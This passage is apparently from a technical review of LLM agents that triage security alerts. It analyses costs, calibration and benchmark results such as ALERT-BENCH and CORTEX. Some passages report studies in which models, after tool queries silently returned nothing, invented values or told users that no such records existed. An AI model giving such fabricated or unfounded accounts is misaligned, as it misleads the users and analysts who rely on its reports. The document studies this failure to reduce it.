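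Checking the register is different, because an entry there would justify closing the alert. The check has about a 20% chance of saving a $20 review, so it is worth about $3.60 after subtracting the expected loss from the small risk of closing a real attack.

The login search, which was worthless for an alert already going to an analyst, is worth running on an alert with a probability of one in 20,000 that the SOC is about to dismiss at an expected cost of $10. A successful login would raise the probability to about one in 4,000 and justify a review. Averaged over both possible results, the search reduces the expected cost to about $7, so it is worth up to $3.

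A whole investigation in the experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues cost less than ten cents with either commercial model, so money will seldom be a reason not to search further. Delay is a more serious concern, since an intruder can keep working while the agent searches. Valuing searches one at a time also leaves out their combined value, because four independent searches may together justify dismissing an alert when none of them would alone.

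### Stated confidence and calibration

These calculations all need a value for *p*. A model's confidence in its verdict can supply one only if it is *calibrated*, which means that P(correct | confidence = *c*) = *c* for every value of *c* the model uses. For example, a model should be right 80% of the time when it assigns 80% confidence (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*). For a benign verdict, the probability of an attack is then 1 − *c*.

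Researchers commonly measure how well stated confidence matches accuracy in two ways. *Expected calibration error* groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The *Brier score* averages the squared difference between each stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both.

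A calibrated confidence can still be useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy has no calibration error but doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the invented SOC, a model that labelled every alert benign with a confidence of 0.999 would be perfectly calibrated but would miss every attack.

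General tests show that calibration varies a lot between models. Michael and colleagues found that 11 models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, and were most overconfident on hard questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, tested 15 models on four-choice questions. The best two roughly matched a human tester, while five scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence. Neither test used security alerts, and newer models may be better calibrated.

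Such tests are far too imprecise to show whether an agent's verdicts meet the dismissal threshold. With a threshold of one in 10,000, closing an alert requires a calibrated confidence above 0.9999 that it is benign. A calibrated confidence of 0.9 would mean a one-in-ten chance of an attack and an expected cost of $20,000. To show with 95% statistical confidence that the attack rate in a group of dismissals is below the threshold, a team would have to review about 30,000 of them and find no attacks. At $20 each, the reviews would cost about $600,000.

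Training can improve calibration. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained an agent's confidence at each step against the final outcome of its task. This reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 in a simulated household, but even an average error of 0.01 would be a hundred times the dismissal threshold.

An agent's confidence can also be calibrated for one step but wrong for the whole run, a distinction that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines formally. The verdict step may judge summaries accurately, but its confidence does not account for evidence that an earlier step missed or left out.

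Calibration may not hold at another SOC either. Suppose a model calibrated on Tsegai and colleagues' test, where 18% of alerts are attacks, gives an alert a 1% chance of being an attack. Elkan's formula for changing the base rate reduces that to about one in 22,000 at the invented SOC, so evidence that justifies escalating the alert in the test would justify dismissing it there. At a site with more attacks than the test, the model would underestimate the chance of an attack, which is the more dangerous error. The formula also assumes that only the base rate changes, but the attacks often change as well. Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026), in *Escalate or Close*, left one family of web attacks out of a detector's training data. Over ten training runs, the detector gave between 37% and 60% of those attacks a probability below 0.05, although it caught nearly all of them when the family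 was included in training.

Canale recommends calculating confidence separately from the text the model writes, for instance from the probability it assigns to its verdict, and calibrating it on alerts kept out of training. He did not test this, but his fine-tuned models show why the confidence stated in the text is not enough, because they gave 0.9 with every answer.

### Where the assumptions fail

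The cost of a missed attack is the least certain number in these calculations, and changing it can reverse the conclusion. If *m* were $20,000 instead of $200,000, the threshold would be one in 1,000, and the three-step system with a recall of 0.81 would cost about $48,000, far less than reading everything. An intruder on the server that controls every password costs more than one on a guest laptop, so a SOC needs different thresholds for different machines.

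The review cost is not fixed either. Once analysts are fully occupied, each extra escalation delays another alert that may be more urgent. Analysts also miss attacks. If they catch only 80% of those they review, escalating prevents less harm, so the threshold for escalating rises from one in 10,000 to one in 8,000. This correction is not very reassuring, because alert fatigue could make analysts less accurate and the threshold a less useful guide to safety.

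Treating every alert as a separate attack is another simplification. In November 2021, an intruder broke into a server at the supercomputing centre through a badly configured database. Yang and colleagues' timeline of the break-in includes about 1,100 alerts, of which 1,069 were of one kind. This break-in seems to account for nearly all the 1,114 alerts they traced to successful attacks. Dismissing one of those alerts would not have meant missing the attack, but a system that misjudged one of the 1,069 would probably have misjudged the rest. Of the 11 successful attacks during the four years of alert data, four could not be detected from the network alerts, so even perfect triage would have missed them.

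Different systems' errors are not independent either. Tsegai and colleagues ran five investigation methods on 225 attack alerts. If the methods' errors had been independent, all five would have missed the same alert about nine times. All five missed the same alert 26 times, so agreement among several methods is weaker evidence for closing an alert than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

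Attackers can also deliberately change the probabilities. An intruder who learns that the SOC closes alerts from approved scanners has a reason to take over a scanner. A larger share of attacks would then come from registered scanners, and a dismissal rule based on last year's cases would be least reliable against attackers who had studied it.

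## Experiments that compare the loop with simpler set-ups

A three-step loop costs more to run than a single model call and has more points where errors can occur, so it is worth building only if it makes better decisions. Eilertsen and colleagues tested whether it does by comparing their workflow with a single call to the verdict step.

The experiments used two 30-minute sets of logs from the same web server. The first covers part of the staged attack, and the second covers a period with no attack, according to the dataset's labels. Every run started from the same "Suspicious behaviour" alert, so the right verdict was malicious for the first set and benign for the second. The simpler set-up used the same verdict prompt as the full workflow, but the verdict step received only the alert and the counts from the overview query.

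### One attack and one quiet period

The researchers ran four models 100 times on each set of logs, with and without the workflow. The verdict columns give the number of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts, in that order.

| Logs | Model | Single call | Workflow | Runs with a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 |
| Attack | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 15 |
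| Attack | Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 0 |
| Attack | Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 37 |
| Harmless | GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 98 |
| Harmless | Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 14 / 86 | 1 / 89 / 10 | 75 |
| Harmless | Qwen3 30B | 0 / 63 / 37 | 1 / 85 / 14 | 0 |
| Harmless | Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 48 | 35 |

No single call labelled the attack malicious. With the workflow, the models did so in 93% of runs on average.

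The rise from 0% with a single call to 93% with the workflow overstates the gain in safety. According to the paper's text, every model wrongly called the attack benign in the single-call runs, but the results show that 264 of those 400 runs ended uncertain. If the SOC sends uncertain alerts to an analyst, the attack is dismissed only when the verdict is benign, which happened in 136 runs with the single call and 7 with the workflow. That is still a large improvement, although 100 of the 136 came from Gemma, which answered benign to every input.

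Each benign verdict on the harmless logs saves an analyst a review. The workflow raised their number from 177 to 226 out of 400, a much smaller change. Gemma's benign verdicts fell from 100 to 52, but the earlier ones were uninformative because it also called the attack benign.

GPT-5-mini's final verdict was malicious in every attack run and uncertain in every harmless run. That could help analysts choose which alert to read first, but it would not reduce the number of alerts they need to review.

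### What the second round added

Second rounds of investigation cannot explain most of the improvement. Qwen never started one, yet it was right in 95 attack runs and 85 harmless runs. GPT-5-mini reached each of its 100 correct verdicts on the attack in one round. On the harmless logs, it went back for more data in 98 runs, but all 100 runs ended with an uncertain verdict.

The Claude 3 Haiku results are the strongest evidence for looping. Only 25 of its harmless runs finished after one round, so at least 64 of its 89 benign verdicts must have come after a second. The new searches may have filled a gap in the evidence, or the model may have been more likely to close an alert the second time, which would be dangerous. Haiku did not dismiss any of the attack runs, including the 15 that went to a second round, but 15 runs of one attack provide little reassurance. Running the verdict step twice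 on the first round's evidence would help distinguish between the two explanations.

### Looping or access to evidence

The two set-ups also gave the model different evidence. The overview query counts Suricata's network records, but the 286 failed logins were in the server's text logs, which only the workflow searched. The model could not have inferred these logins from the overview, so "uncertain" was a sensible answer. The experiment mostly shows that models decide better when they have the relevant evidence.

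A fairer baseline would run the predefined queries and a fixed keyword search every time, then pass all the results to the verdict step in one call. Comparing this baseline with the workflow would show what the model's own planning adds. The researchers could then add the summary step and the second round one at a time. Tsegai and colleagues come closer to this test because they give single-pass and iterative methods the same model and the same access to logs.

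The prompts also gave hints about the answer. Two of the behaviours listed in the investigation prompt are the main findings in the paper's worked example, and the prompt suggests "failure" as a search word. The experiment therefore does not show how the workflow handles an attack whose behaviours are not listed in the prompt.

Running the same case 100 times measures consistency. GPT-5-mini's perfect score means it would probably fail on this attack less than 3% of the time. Because all 100 runs used the same attack, the score provides almost no evidence of how the model would handle a different one.

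The harmless case is just as narrow. Eilertsen and colleagues chose it because it contained no attack, and they did not look for activity that resembled one. Their test therefore has no clear example of a benign trigger, the most common kind of alert at the supercomputing centre. Even so, 43% of the workflow's runs on the harmless case ended uncertain. They describe the work as a proof of concept and call for tests with more attacks and real alerts.

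### One agent or several

Wei and colleagues made a closer comparison with CORTEX, a system from George Mason University and the company Fluency Security. They compared it with a single agent that had the same tools and the same limits on searches and turns, and with a model that had no tools.

In CORTEX, an orchestrator manages the process, and a behaviour-analysis agent matches the alert to one or more workflows, such as those for new user accounts, risky logins or suspicious commands. Each workflow has an agent that gathers evidence. A final agent combines the results and escalates the alert if any workflow does.

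The alerts came from several thousand real investigations, with names and addresses disguised. Wei and colleagues call an alert "actionable" if it deserved escalation.

| | Model without tools | Single agent with tools | CORTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 on actionable alerts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| False-positive rate | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Recall, calculated from the paper's scores | 65% | 69% | 78% |
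| Tool calls per alert | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Tokens per alert | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Median time per alert | 28 s | 44.6 s | 152.4 s |

The paper does not report recall, but it can be calculated from the other scores. CORTEX's F1 scores of 0.78 for actionable alerts and 0.86 for non-actionable alerts imply that, for every 100 errors, it made about 177 correct escalations and 307 correct dismissals. Its false-positive rate of 14.2% implies that about 51 of those errors were false alarms and the other 49 were actionable alerts it wrongly dismissed. Recall is therefore 177 ÷ (177 + 49), or 78%.

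This calculation uses the usual definition of the false-positive rate, the share of harmless alerts that the system escalates. The paper describes the rate as computed on non-actionable predictions, which would make it a measure of wrong dismissals. Only the usual definition gives the same share of actionable alerts, 39%, in all three rows, as a shared test set requires. The other definition gives shares from 39% to 43%. For CORTEX, both definitions give a recall of about 78%.

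CORTEX had fewer false positives than the single agent and wrongly dismissed fewer alerts, but it still dismissed more than a fifth of the alerts that deserved escalation. Its recall is well below 0.905, the break-even point for automatic dismissal in the invented SOC.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from dividing up the work. CORTEX made more than twice as many tool calls as the single agent, so it usually had more evidence. Its workflows also contain fixed rules. For example, an alert about a file on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, is actionable if its risk score exceeds 1,000, a test that one line of code could run. The single agent received instructions and worked examples for each workflow, but the paper does not say whether these included the rules. If they did not, adding them might have narrowed the gap.

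Some of the rules look like unsafe reasons to close an alert. One treats a malicious command in PowerShell, the Windows scripting tool, as actionable only if the user is an administrator. In one of the paper's case studies, CORTEX dismisses an alert about an outside guest joining a company's finance group because the guest has no administrator rights. An intruder could do serious damage in either situation. The escalate-if-any rule would catch such an alert only if another workflow also received and flagged it.

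The extra time matters less, because CORTEX met its designers' target of about three minutes per alert, and alerts often wait much longer for a human analyst. At roughly 150 seconds each, 1,000 alerts would take about 42 hours, so a SOC that receives that many a day would need at least two copies of the system running in parallel.

### When the evidence comes with the alert

Models do much better when somebody has already found the right evidence. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* includes a triage test of 135 alerts, each with a recording of network traffic. The agent could use any tool to examine the recording before deciding whether the alert was real.

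The researchers produced the alerts by running the public rules of Suricata and Snort, another intrusion detector, on two collections of traffic. The first collection supplied 50 attacks and 50 false positives, and the second supplied 5 attacks and 30 false positives. The table gives the number of correct decisions.

| Model | Attacks, first set (of 50) | Harmless, first set (of 50) | Attacks, second set (of 5) | Harmless, second set (of 30) |
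|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 50 | 4 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 42 | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 32 | 4 | 14 |

GPT-5 dismissed all 80 harmless alerts and missed 3 of the 55 attacks. These are excellent results, but the task leaves out much of the difficulty of triage. Tsegai and colleagues point out that the agent does not have to decide what to retrieve from the organisation's logs. The first collection also keeps attack traffic and harmless traffic in separate files, so any sign of an attack in a recording is enough to classify the alert as an attack. In a working SOC, the logs around a false alarm may contain traces of an unrelated attack.

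The triage test did not compare the loop with a simpler set-up, so it does not show whether the loop helped. The best clue comes from the benchmark's 25 longer investigations, where the researchers removed the instruction to reason before each action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on memory forensics fell from 70% to 47%, and GPT-4o's from 57% to 37%. For GPT-5, the researchers found no significant difference. They suggest that newer models may need less such structure, so teams have good reason to retest the simpler version whenever they change models.

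### Too few attacks to tell

All four models caught four of the five attacks in the second collection, so GPT-4o-mini, which got more than half of the harmless alerts wrong, has the same recall there as GPT-5. Five attacks are too few to separate a good system from a poor one. Even with all 55 attacks, GPT-5's 3 misses are consistent with a true miss rate of about 1% to 15%.

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) includes an even smaller test, which compared fixed rules with a small Mistral language model on six invented alerts. The rules had a recall of 0.75 and the model 1.00, and neither raised a false alarm. The simulated time to triage an alert fell from 7.5 minutes to 6.

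With only six alerts, a recall of 0.75 must mean three attacks out of four, so the whole difference comes from one alert. A system that missed half of all attacks would still catch four out of four about 6% of the time. Only two alerts were harmless, so the perfect precision is equally uninformative. Lazer and colleagues built the system as a minimal prototype, and it shows that such a pipeline can run. But six alerts are far too few to support their conclusion that language models can reduce missed detections without losing precision.

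### Systems that never search

If the alert already contains enough information, a single pass may be better. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage*, trained small models to grade an alert's risk as low, medium, high or critical. A model in the cloud first categorises the alert. A specialised model on the organisation's own computers then writes three to five short points of evidence and grades the risk.

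| Method | Correct risk grade | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning, specialised models | 94.2% | 2.31 s |
| Long reasoning | 90.1% | 3.89 s |
| Trained model with outside lookups | 87.5% | 3.12 s |
| Trained model, answer only | 85.3% | 2.67 s |
| Conventional classifier | 82.1% | 1.89 s |
| Untrained model | 67.2% | 3.45 s |

The model with outside lookups could check the reputation of addresses and search databases of software flaws, yet it did worse than two methods that used only the alert. This result is weak evidence about triage that depends on who owns a machine, because grading risk probably requires less local context than deciding whether the activity was legitimate.

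The system found 93.5% of high-risk and critical alerts. Zhao and colleagues consider missing the remaining 6.5% acceptable because an organisation has other defences. When they moved the system to network traffic from a different source, with unfamiliar kinds of attack, it found only 68.3%, so a SOC that installed such a system without retraining it could miss nearly a third of its most serious alerts. Further training on 500 examples of the new traffic raised the share found to 80.1%, and a more elaborate method reached 85.9%.

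Small differences between the methods warrant some caution because the paper reports some details inconsistently. It gives the reduction in token use as 68% in some places and 29% in others. It also gives two values for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is.

### Newer models

All the commercial models in these comparisons now have successors. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, dates from March 2024. Google deprecated Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2025, and Anthropic deprecated Claude 3.5 Sonnet a month later. Eilertsen and colleagues also chose small, cheap models, so their results are a poor guide to how the best current models would perform in the same workflow.

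A more recent test suggests that a stronger model does not make up for missing context. In *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026) at the security company CrowdStrike used alerts from Windows computers that analysts at a large SOC had labelled. Each model received one alert record, including the command lines of the programs involved and how common they were, and had to classify the alert as malicious or benign without searching further.

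On a sample of 1,000 alerts, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly labelled 97% of the benign alerts but also labelled 53% of the malicious ones benign. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 49% of the malicious alerts, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 69%. About 61% of the sample was malicious, far more than in a typical alert queue, but a lower proportion would not by itself change these miss rates.

The models had no "uncertain" label, which GPT-5-mini used in the experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues every time it lacked the log evidence.

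Khanna and colleagues then trained an open model with 30 billion parameters for the task. It wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and a second trained model estimated the chance that the verdict was right. The pair reached 82.6% accuracy on the full test set. For comparison, the researchers trained the same base model to give only a label.

They set each system's confidence cut-off on earlier data so that at least 98% of the alerts it closed automatically would be benign. Their analysts were comfortable with that level, which allows up to a 2% chance that a closed alert is an attack. That is 200 times the dismissal threshold in the invented SOC. Reviews at the real SOC take about an hour each, so they cost more than the $20 assumed for the invented one, but not 200 times more.

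In the test week, the reasoning system closed 65% of the benign alerts, compared with 22% for the label-only system. But 9.2% of the alerts it closed were malicious, compared with 1.7% for the label-only system, so it closed about 17 times as many malicious alerts. Part of its apparent advantage came from missing the safety target, which the label-only system met. A fair comparison would adjust the cut-offs until both systems were equally safe in the same week.

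Fixed rules also did surprisingly well. Before the main training, Khanna and colleagues used software to improve the model's prompt automatically. The software wrote strict numerical cut-offs into the instructions, and with these the model reached 87.5% accuracy on the validation data, compared with 87.7% after the full training. The researchers rejected the cut-offs because they were brittle and produced explanations that did not help analysts. Still, the much simpler system was nearly as accurate, which raises the question of how much of a complex system's accuracy comes from a few good rules. The same question applies to CORTEX because it uses thresholds.

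In November 2026, Canale reported a similar trade-off in a simulated network, where model triage closed about 90% of the false alarms but also removed 31% to 44% of the attack cases that earlier stages had detected.

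## What investigation records show about missed attacks

A wrong verdict shows that a system missed an attack, but not where the investigation failed. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published a study that recorded the searches, results and decisions in 6,235 alert investigations. The records link many missed attacks to searches that found nothing, and show that asking a model to check its own decision usually made the outcome worse.

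### Four days of replayed logs

The logs come from a simulated company at the Austrian Institute of Technology. Scripts simulate employees logging in to their mail and sharing files. An attacker scans the network, plants a file that lets outsiders run commands on a web server, cracks passwords and gains administrator rights. A separate attack sends stolen files out of the network, hidden in requests to look up internet addresses. Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger (2023), in *Introducing a New Alert Data Set for Multi-Step Attack Analysis*, ran detection tools on eight variations of this simulation and matched the alerts to the attacker's actions.

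Tsegai and colleagues chose the variation with the fewest alerts, which covers four days. They replayed its logs in their original order through Wazuh, a free SIEM with its own detection rules, and sampled 1,247 alerts. They count the 225 that match log events from the attack as attack alerts and the other 1,022 as benign. They call the resulting test ALERT-BENCH.

Each investigation starts from a single alert. The system can search the surrounding logs and alerts but never sees the correct label.

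Most of the benign alerts are benign triggers. Landauer and colleagues give the example of an antivirus program that checks for updates about once an hour. The experiment by Eilertsen and colleagues had no benign triggers.

### Five ways to investigate

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common methods of organising a model's work:

- *Direct-Prompt* reads the alert, makes a few tool calls and decides in one pass.
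- *ReAct* works in a loop, using each result to choose the next search.
- *Self-Consistency* runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote.
- *Self-Refine* investigates, criticises its own decision and may revise it.
- *Chain-of-Verification* (CoVe) writes questions to check its decision, answers them and then may revise it.

All five used the same tools and the same model, GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. Each investigated every alert once. Some counts in the table below do not appear in the paper but can be calculated from its scores.

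| Method | Tool calls allowed | Attacks missed (of 225) | False alarms (of 1,022) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 3 | 91 | 1 | 0.744 |
| ReAct | 5 | 116 | 15 | 0.625 |
| Self-Consistency | 3 × 5 | 122 | 3 | 0.622 |
| Self-Refine | 7 | 115 | 65 | 0.550 |
| CoVe | 10 | 158 | 69 | 0.371 |

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts. It used about 5,000 tokens per alert, at a cost of under two cents. CoVe used about 33,000 tokens per alert, at a cost of almost eleven cents, and missed 67 more attacks.

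Most of the attack alerts were recognisable, since 199 of the 225 were escalated by at least one of the five methods. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would have caught 88% of the attacks. It would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts, so analysts would have received 27% of the sample in total. The methods rarely raised the same false alarm, so each one added to the number of harmless alerts.

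### Dismissal after an empty result

The methods dismissed attacks much more often when none of their searches returned a record. The counts for three of the methods were again calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Method | Attacks dismissed when no search found records | Attacks dismissed when at least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 44 of 55 (80%) | 47 of 170 (28%) |
| ReAct | 69 of 70 (99%) | 47 of 155 (30%) |
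| Self-Refine | 50 of 52 (96%) | 65 of 173 (38%) |

Self-Consistency and CoVe also dismissed at least 88% of attacks when they found nothing.

This explains why ReAct did worse than Direct-Prompt despite being allowed more searches. Each method dismissed 47 attacks after finding records, so the whole difference of 25 missed attacks comes from investigations that found none. ReAct found no records more often, and when that happened, it almost always closed the alert.

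Further searching often made agents more likely to dismiss an attack. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attacks when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Some of this difference is a selection effect, because an agent that finds clear evidence at once has no reason to keep searching. Still, a third or fourth search did not make up for early searches that found nothing.

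Dismissing an alert after finding no records was no safer than dismissing one at random. Across the five methods, investigations that found no records led to 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. Attacks made up 18.4% of these dismissals, compared with 18.0% of the whole sample. By Bayes' rule, the empty results gave no reason to lower the probability of an attack.

Empty search results explain only some of the missed attacks. The methods missed attacks 602 times in all, and in 391 of those cases at least one search had returned records. An agent whose searches always returned records would still miss many attacks if it misread the records or retrieved the wrong ones.

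### Hard cases or poor searches

The link between empty search results and missed attacks may not be causal. An attack that leaves few traces could lead to both an empty search and a wrong verdict, regardless of how the model interpreted the search.

Tsegai and colleagues use the benign alerts as a control. Finding no records changed the share of these alerts dismissed by at most 2.8 percentage points. They take this to mean that the result of a search matters little when dismissal is already correct. But this is a weak test of cause, because the methods dismissed nearly all the benign alerts anyway. Direct-Prompt dismissed 1,021 of the 1,022, so an empty result could hardly have raised its share. These methods seem to dismiss by default and escalate when they find something suspicious.

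Comparing two methods on the same alerts is a better test because it keeps the difficulty of the alerts constant. Direct-Prompt and ReAct both found records for 120 of the attacks, of which Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. Only Direct-Prompt found records for another 50 attacks, and it escalated 38 of them. ReAct escalated at most one of those 50, because it escalated only one attack without records in the entire study. Only ReAct found records for another 35 attacks, of which it escalated 29 and Direct-Prompt escalated at most 11.

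The same alert often got a different verdict depending on whether the agent's searches found anything, so hard cases cannot be the whole explanation. This comparison does not show whether the empty results misled the model or the model lacked the evidence it needed. Researchers could test this by rerunning an investigation with the decisive records hidden, once with a search that returns nothing and once with no search.

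Controlled evidence from outside security suggests that empty results mislead models. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models ordinary questions to answer using commercial data services. One service accepted only certain names for a company department and returned zero results, without an error, for any other name. Models looking for information security staff tried "security", "cybersecurity" and "infosec", but the accepted term was "it".

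Only 11 of the 94 runs that ended with zero results included a second attempt with a different term, and none of those attempts succeeded. In 41% of the 94, the model told the user that no such people existed, and in 28% it did so without a caveat. The models made no such claims in control runs where the query returned real data. Li and colleagues are affiliated with the company whose platform they used, but the result is unfavourable to the services on it.

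Listing the accepted terms in the tool's formal description fixed the problem. All 88 queries on that field had failed before the change, and none of the 89 after it did. A SOC could do the same for its log fields, which would probably have prevented the wrong field name in Slack's investigation.

Models are much more likely to answer dishonestly when a tool fails silently than when it reports an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance and made every lookup fail. The model never answered dishonestly when the tool reported an error, but 8.1% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success and returned nothing. For example, it invented a value or read missing data as zero. Requiring the model to say, before answering, whether the lookup had worked cut the share of dishonest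 answers across all types of failure from 14.1% to 0.9%.

The 8.1% is much lower than the dismissal rates in ALERT-BENCH, perhaps because a model asked for a balance can reply that it could not find one. In ALERT-BENCH, the model had to escalate or dismiss, and it had no label for searches that found nothing.

### Review in the same context

Self-Refine and CoVe review a decision in the same context in which it was made. Comparing the decisions before and after review shows what the review changed.

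| | Self-Refine | CoVe |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions repaired | 16 | 25 |
| Correct decisions broken | 79 | 132 |
| Attacks caught, before → after | 116 → 110 | 121 → 67 |
| False alarms, before → after | 8 → 65 | 16 → 69 |
| F1, before → after | 0.665 → 0.550 | 0.669 → 0.371 |

Both methods caught fewer attacks, so the review did not make up for its extra false alarms. CoVe was especially harmful because it lost 54 attacks that its first decision would have sent to an analyst.

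The reviews seldom included new evidence. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the model changed its decision after reviewing the same records.

Part of the imbalance arises because most of the initial decisions were right. Before its review, Self-Refine was right on 1,130 alerts and wrong on 117. The review reversed 7% of the correct decisions and 14% of the wrong ones, so it was somewhat better than chance at picking out errors. But with nearly ten correct decisions for every wrong one, it would have had to fix 68% of the errors to offset the correct decisions it reversed. CoVe's review reversed 12% of the correct decisions and 21% of the wrong ones. Any reviewer faces this problem when the first decision is usually right, and must be very selective about what it overturns.

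Earlier research gives some reason to blame the shared context as well. According to *Cross-Context Review* (2026), several studies found that models cannot reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In one, by Tsui, models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when someone else appeared to have made them.

Tsegai and colleagues did not run the same review prompts in a fresh context, so we cannot tell from this part of their study how much of the harm came from the shared context. AIDA, covered in the next section, moves the challenge to a separate context.

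### No extra effort before closing an alert

Because nobody may look at a dismissed alert again, a cautious investigator would check more before dismissing than before escalating. None of the five methods did so consistently. They averaged between 0.86 and 1.25 times as many tool calls before a dismissal as before an escalation.

Four of the methods averaged fewer searches that returned records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. ReAct averaged 0.92 before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation, and CoVe averaged 1.68 and 2.55. Only Direct-Prompt showed no difference.

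The gap between these averages is harder to interpret because they mix different kinds of alerts. Most dismissals concern benign events such as a single mail login, while most attack alerts come from scans that set off many other alerts within minutes. A search around a scan may return more results because there are more alerts to find. Comparing dismissed and escalated attacks from the same scan would remove much of this difference.

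The number of tool calls is similar because none of the methods requires a more complete investigation before a dismissal, so the model decides when to stop. Ordinary code could enforce such a rule, for example by refusing any dismissal until at least one search has returned records about the user or computer in question. Where the agent had found nothing, this would have blocked all 211 dismissals of attacks, but it would also have delayed the 937 correct dismissals until the agent searched again or a person looked.

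### What two rules would score

ALERT-BENCH is more useful for studying how investigations fail than for measuring how well a system can triage, because of the detection rules that raised its alerts.

| Rule | Attack alerts | Benign alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server returned an error (400) | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated errors for the same source | 33 | 0 |
| Problem setting up an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
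| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| General intrusion-detection event | 0 | 275 |
| Antivirus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |

The two web-server rules raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the benign ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest, without reading the logs, would have a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.978 and an F1 of 0.989. The best of the five methods had an F1 of 0.744.

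This comparison is unfair in one respect, because the lookup depends on knowing the answers. Only an attacker caused errors here, but nobody could have known that in advance, since broken links and mistyped addresses also produce errors on a real website.

But simple methods that don't use the labels also do very well. Uetz and colleagues tested their scoring formulas on alerts from the same simulated four days. Ranking the Wazuh alerts by the rules' own severity levels scored 0.99 out of 1, and counting how many alerts hit the same computer within a minute scored 1.00. A formula that treated rare alerts as more suspicious scored 0.00. It ranked the alerts exactly backwards because the attacker's scans had produced so many of them. Ranking alerts is easier than choosing a cutoff, and the sample was different. Even so, most of the attack alerts in this scenario stand out without any investigation.

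A system can therefore get a high F1 on ALERT-BENCH without investigating well. A prompt that happened to make the model treat web errors as more suspicious could raise the score sharply without helping it detect stolen passwords. Future results on this benchmark should appear next to those of the lookup and the severity ranking.

The test also counts alerts rather than intrusions, so the miss rate of 40.4% does not mean that two in five attackers would have gone unnoticed. Of the attack alerts, 126 come from a search for hidden web pages and 94 from a scan for weaknesses in WordPress, the software that ran the company's internal website. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the first group and 47 of the second, so an analyst would have received many alerts about each scan. The sample contains only two alerts for the more serious step of gaining administrator rights, far too few to estimate how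 often such alerts are missed.

Some of the counted misses may be reasonable decisions. Public websites receive scans constantly, and a busy SOC might choose to close an alert about one failed page request. The WordPress scan came from inside a simulated company and led to a break-in, so in hindsight it should have been escalated, but the label reflects what the attacker did next as well as what the alert showed. In three cases, the log line behind an attack alert was identical to one from benign activity except for the time and process number.

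The comparison between methods is more reliable than the scores, because all five methods used the same alerts, model and tools. The patterns in the records may still be specific to web scans. For instance, searching for the exact page in a failed request often finds nothing else, since a scanner tries each page only once. With an alert about a stolen account, an agent could search for the username, and its searches might fail in different ways or less often.

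### Answering questions about an attack

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents search logs from a wider range of attacks. The logs fill 57 database tables and come from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company's Microsoft cloud systems, including ransomware and the takeover of an email account. The agent receives one alert and some related details, and must answer a question about something further along the attacker's trail, such as the identifier of a compromised account.

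A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains facts from earlier on the trail, with 0.4 points for the step just before the answer, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.338 on the 589 test questions. Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months later, scored 0.606, so the failures that Tsegai and colleagues recorded with GPT-4.1 may be less frequent with newer models.

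Here too, the share of queries that succeeded correlated strongly with the final score across models, at 0.86. Extra turns also helped, at least up to about 15, whereas more searching did not help in ALERT-BENCH.

The difference may come from the task. Every question in ExCyTIn-Bench has an answer somewhere in the logs, so an agent that gets an empty result should always look elsewhere. An agent triaging an alert has no such guarantee and must decide when finding nothing justifies closing the alert. ExCyTIn-Bench contains no harmless alerts, so a high score shows that an agent can trace evidence through the logs, but not whether it can tell when an alert is harmless.

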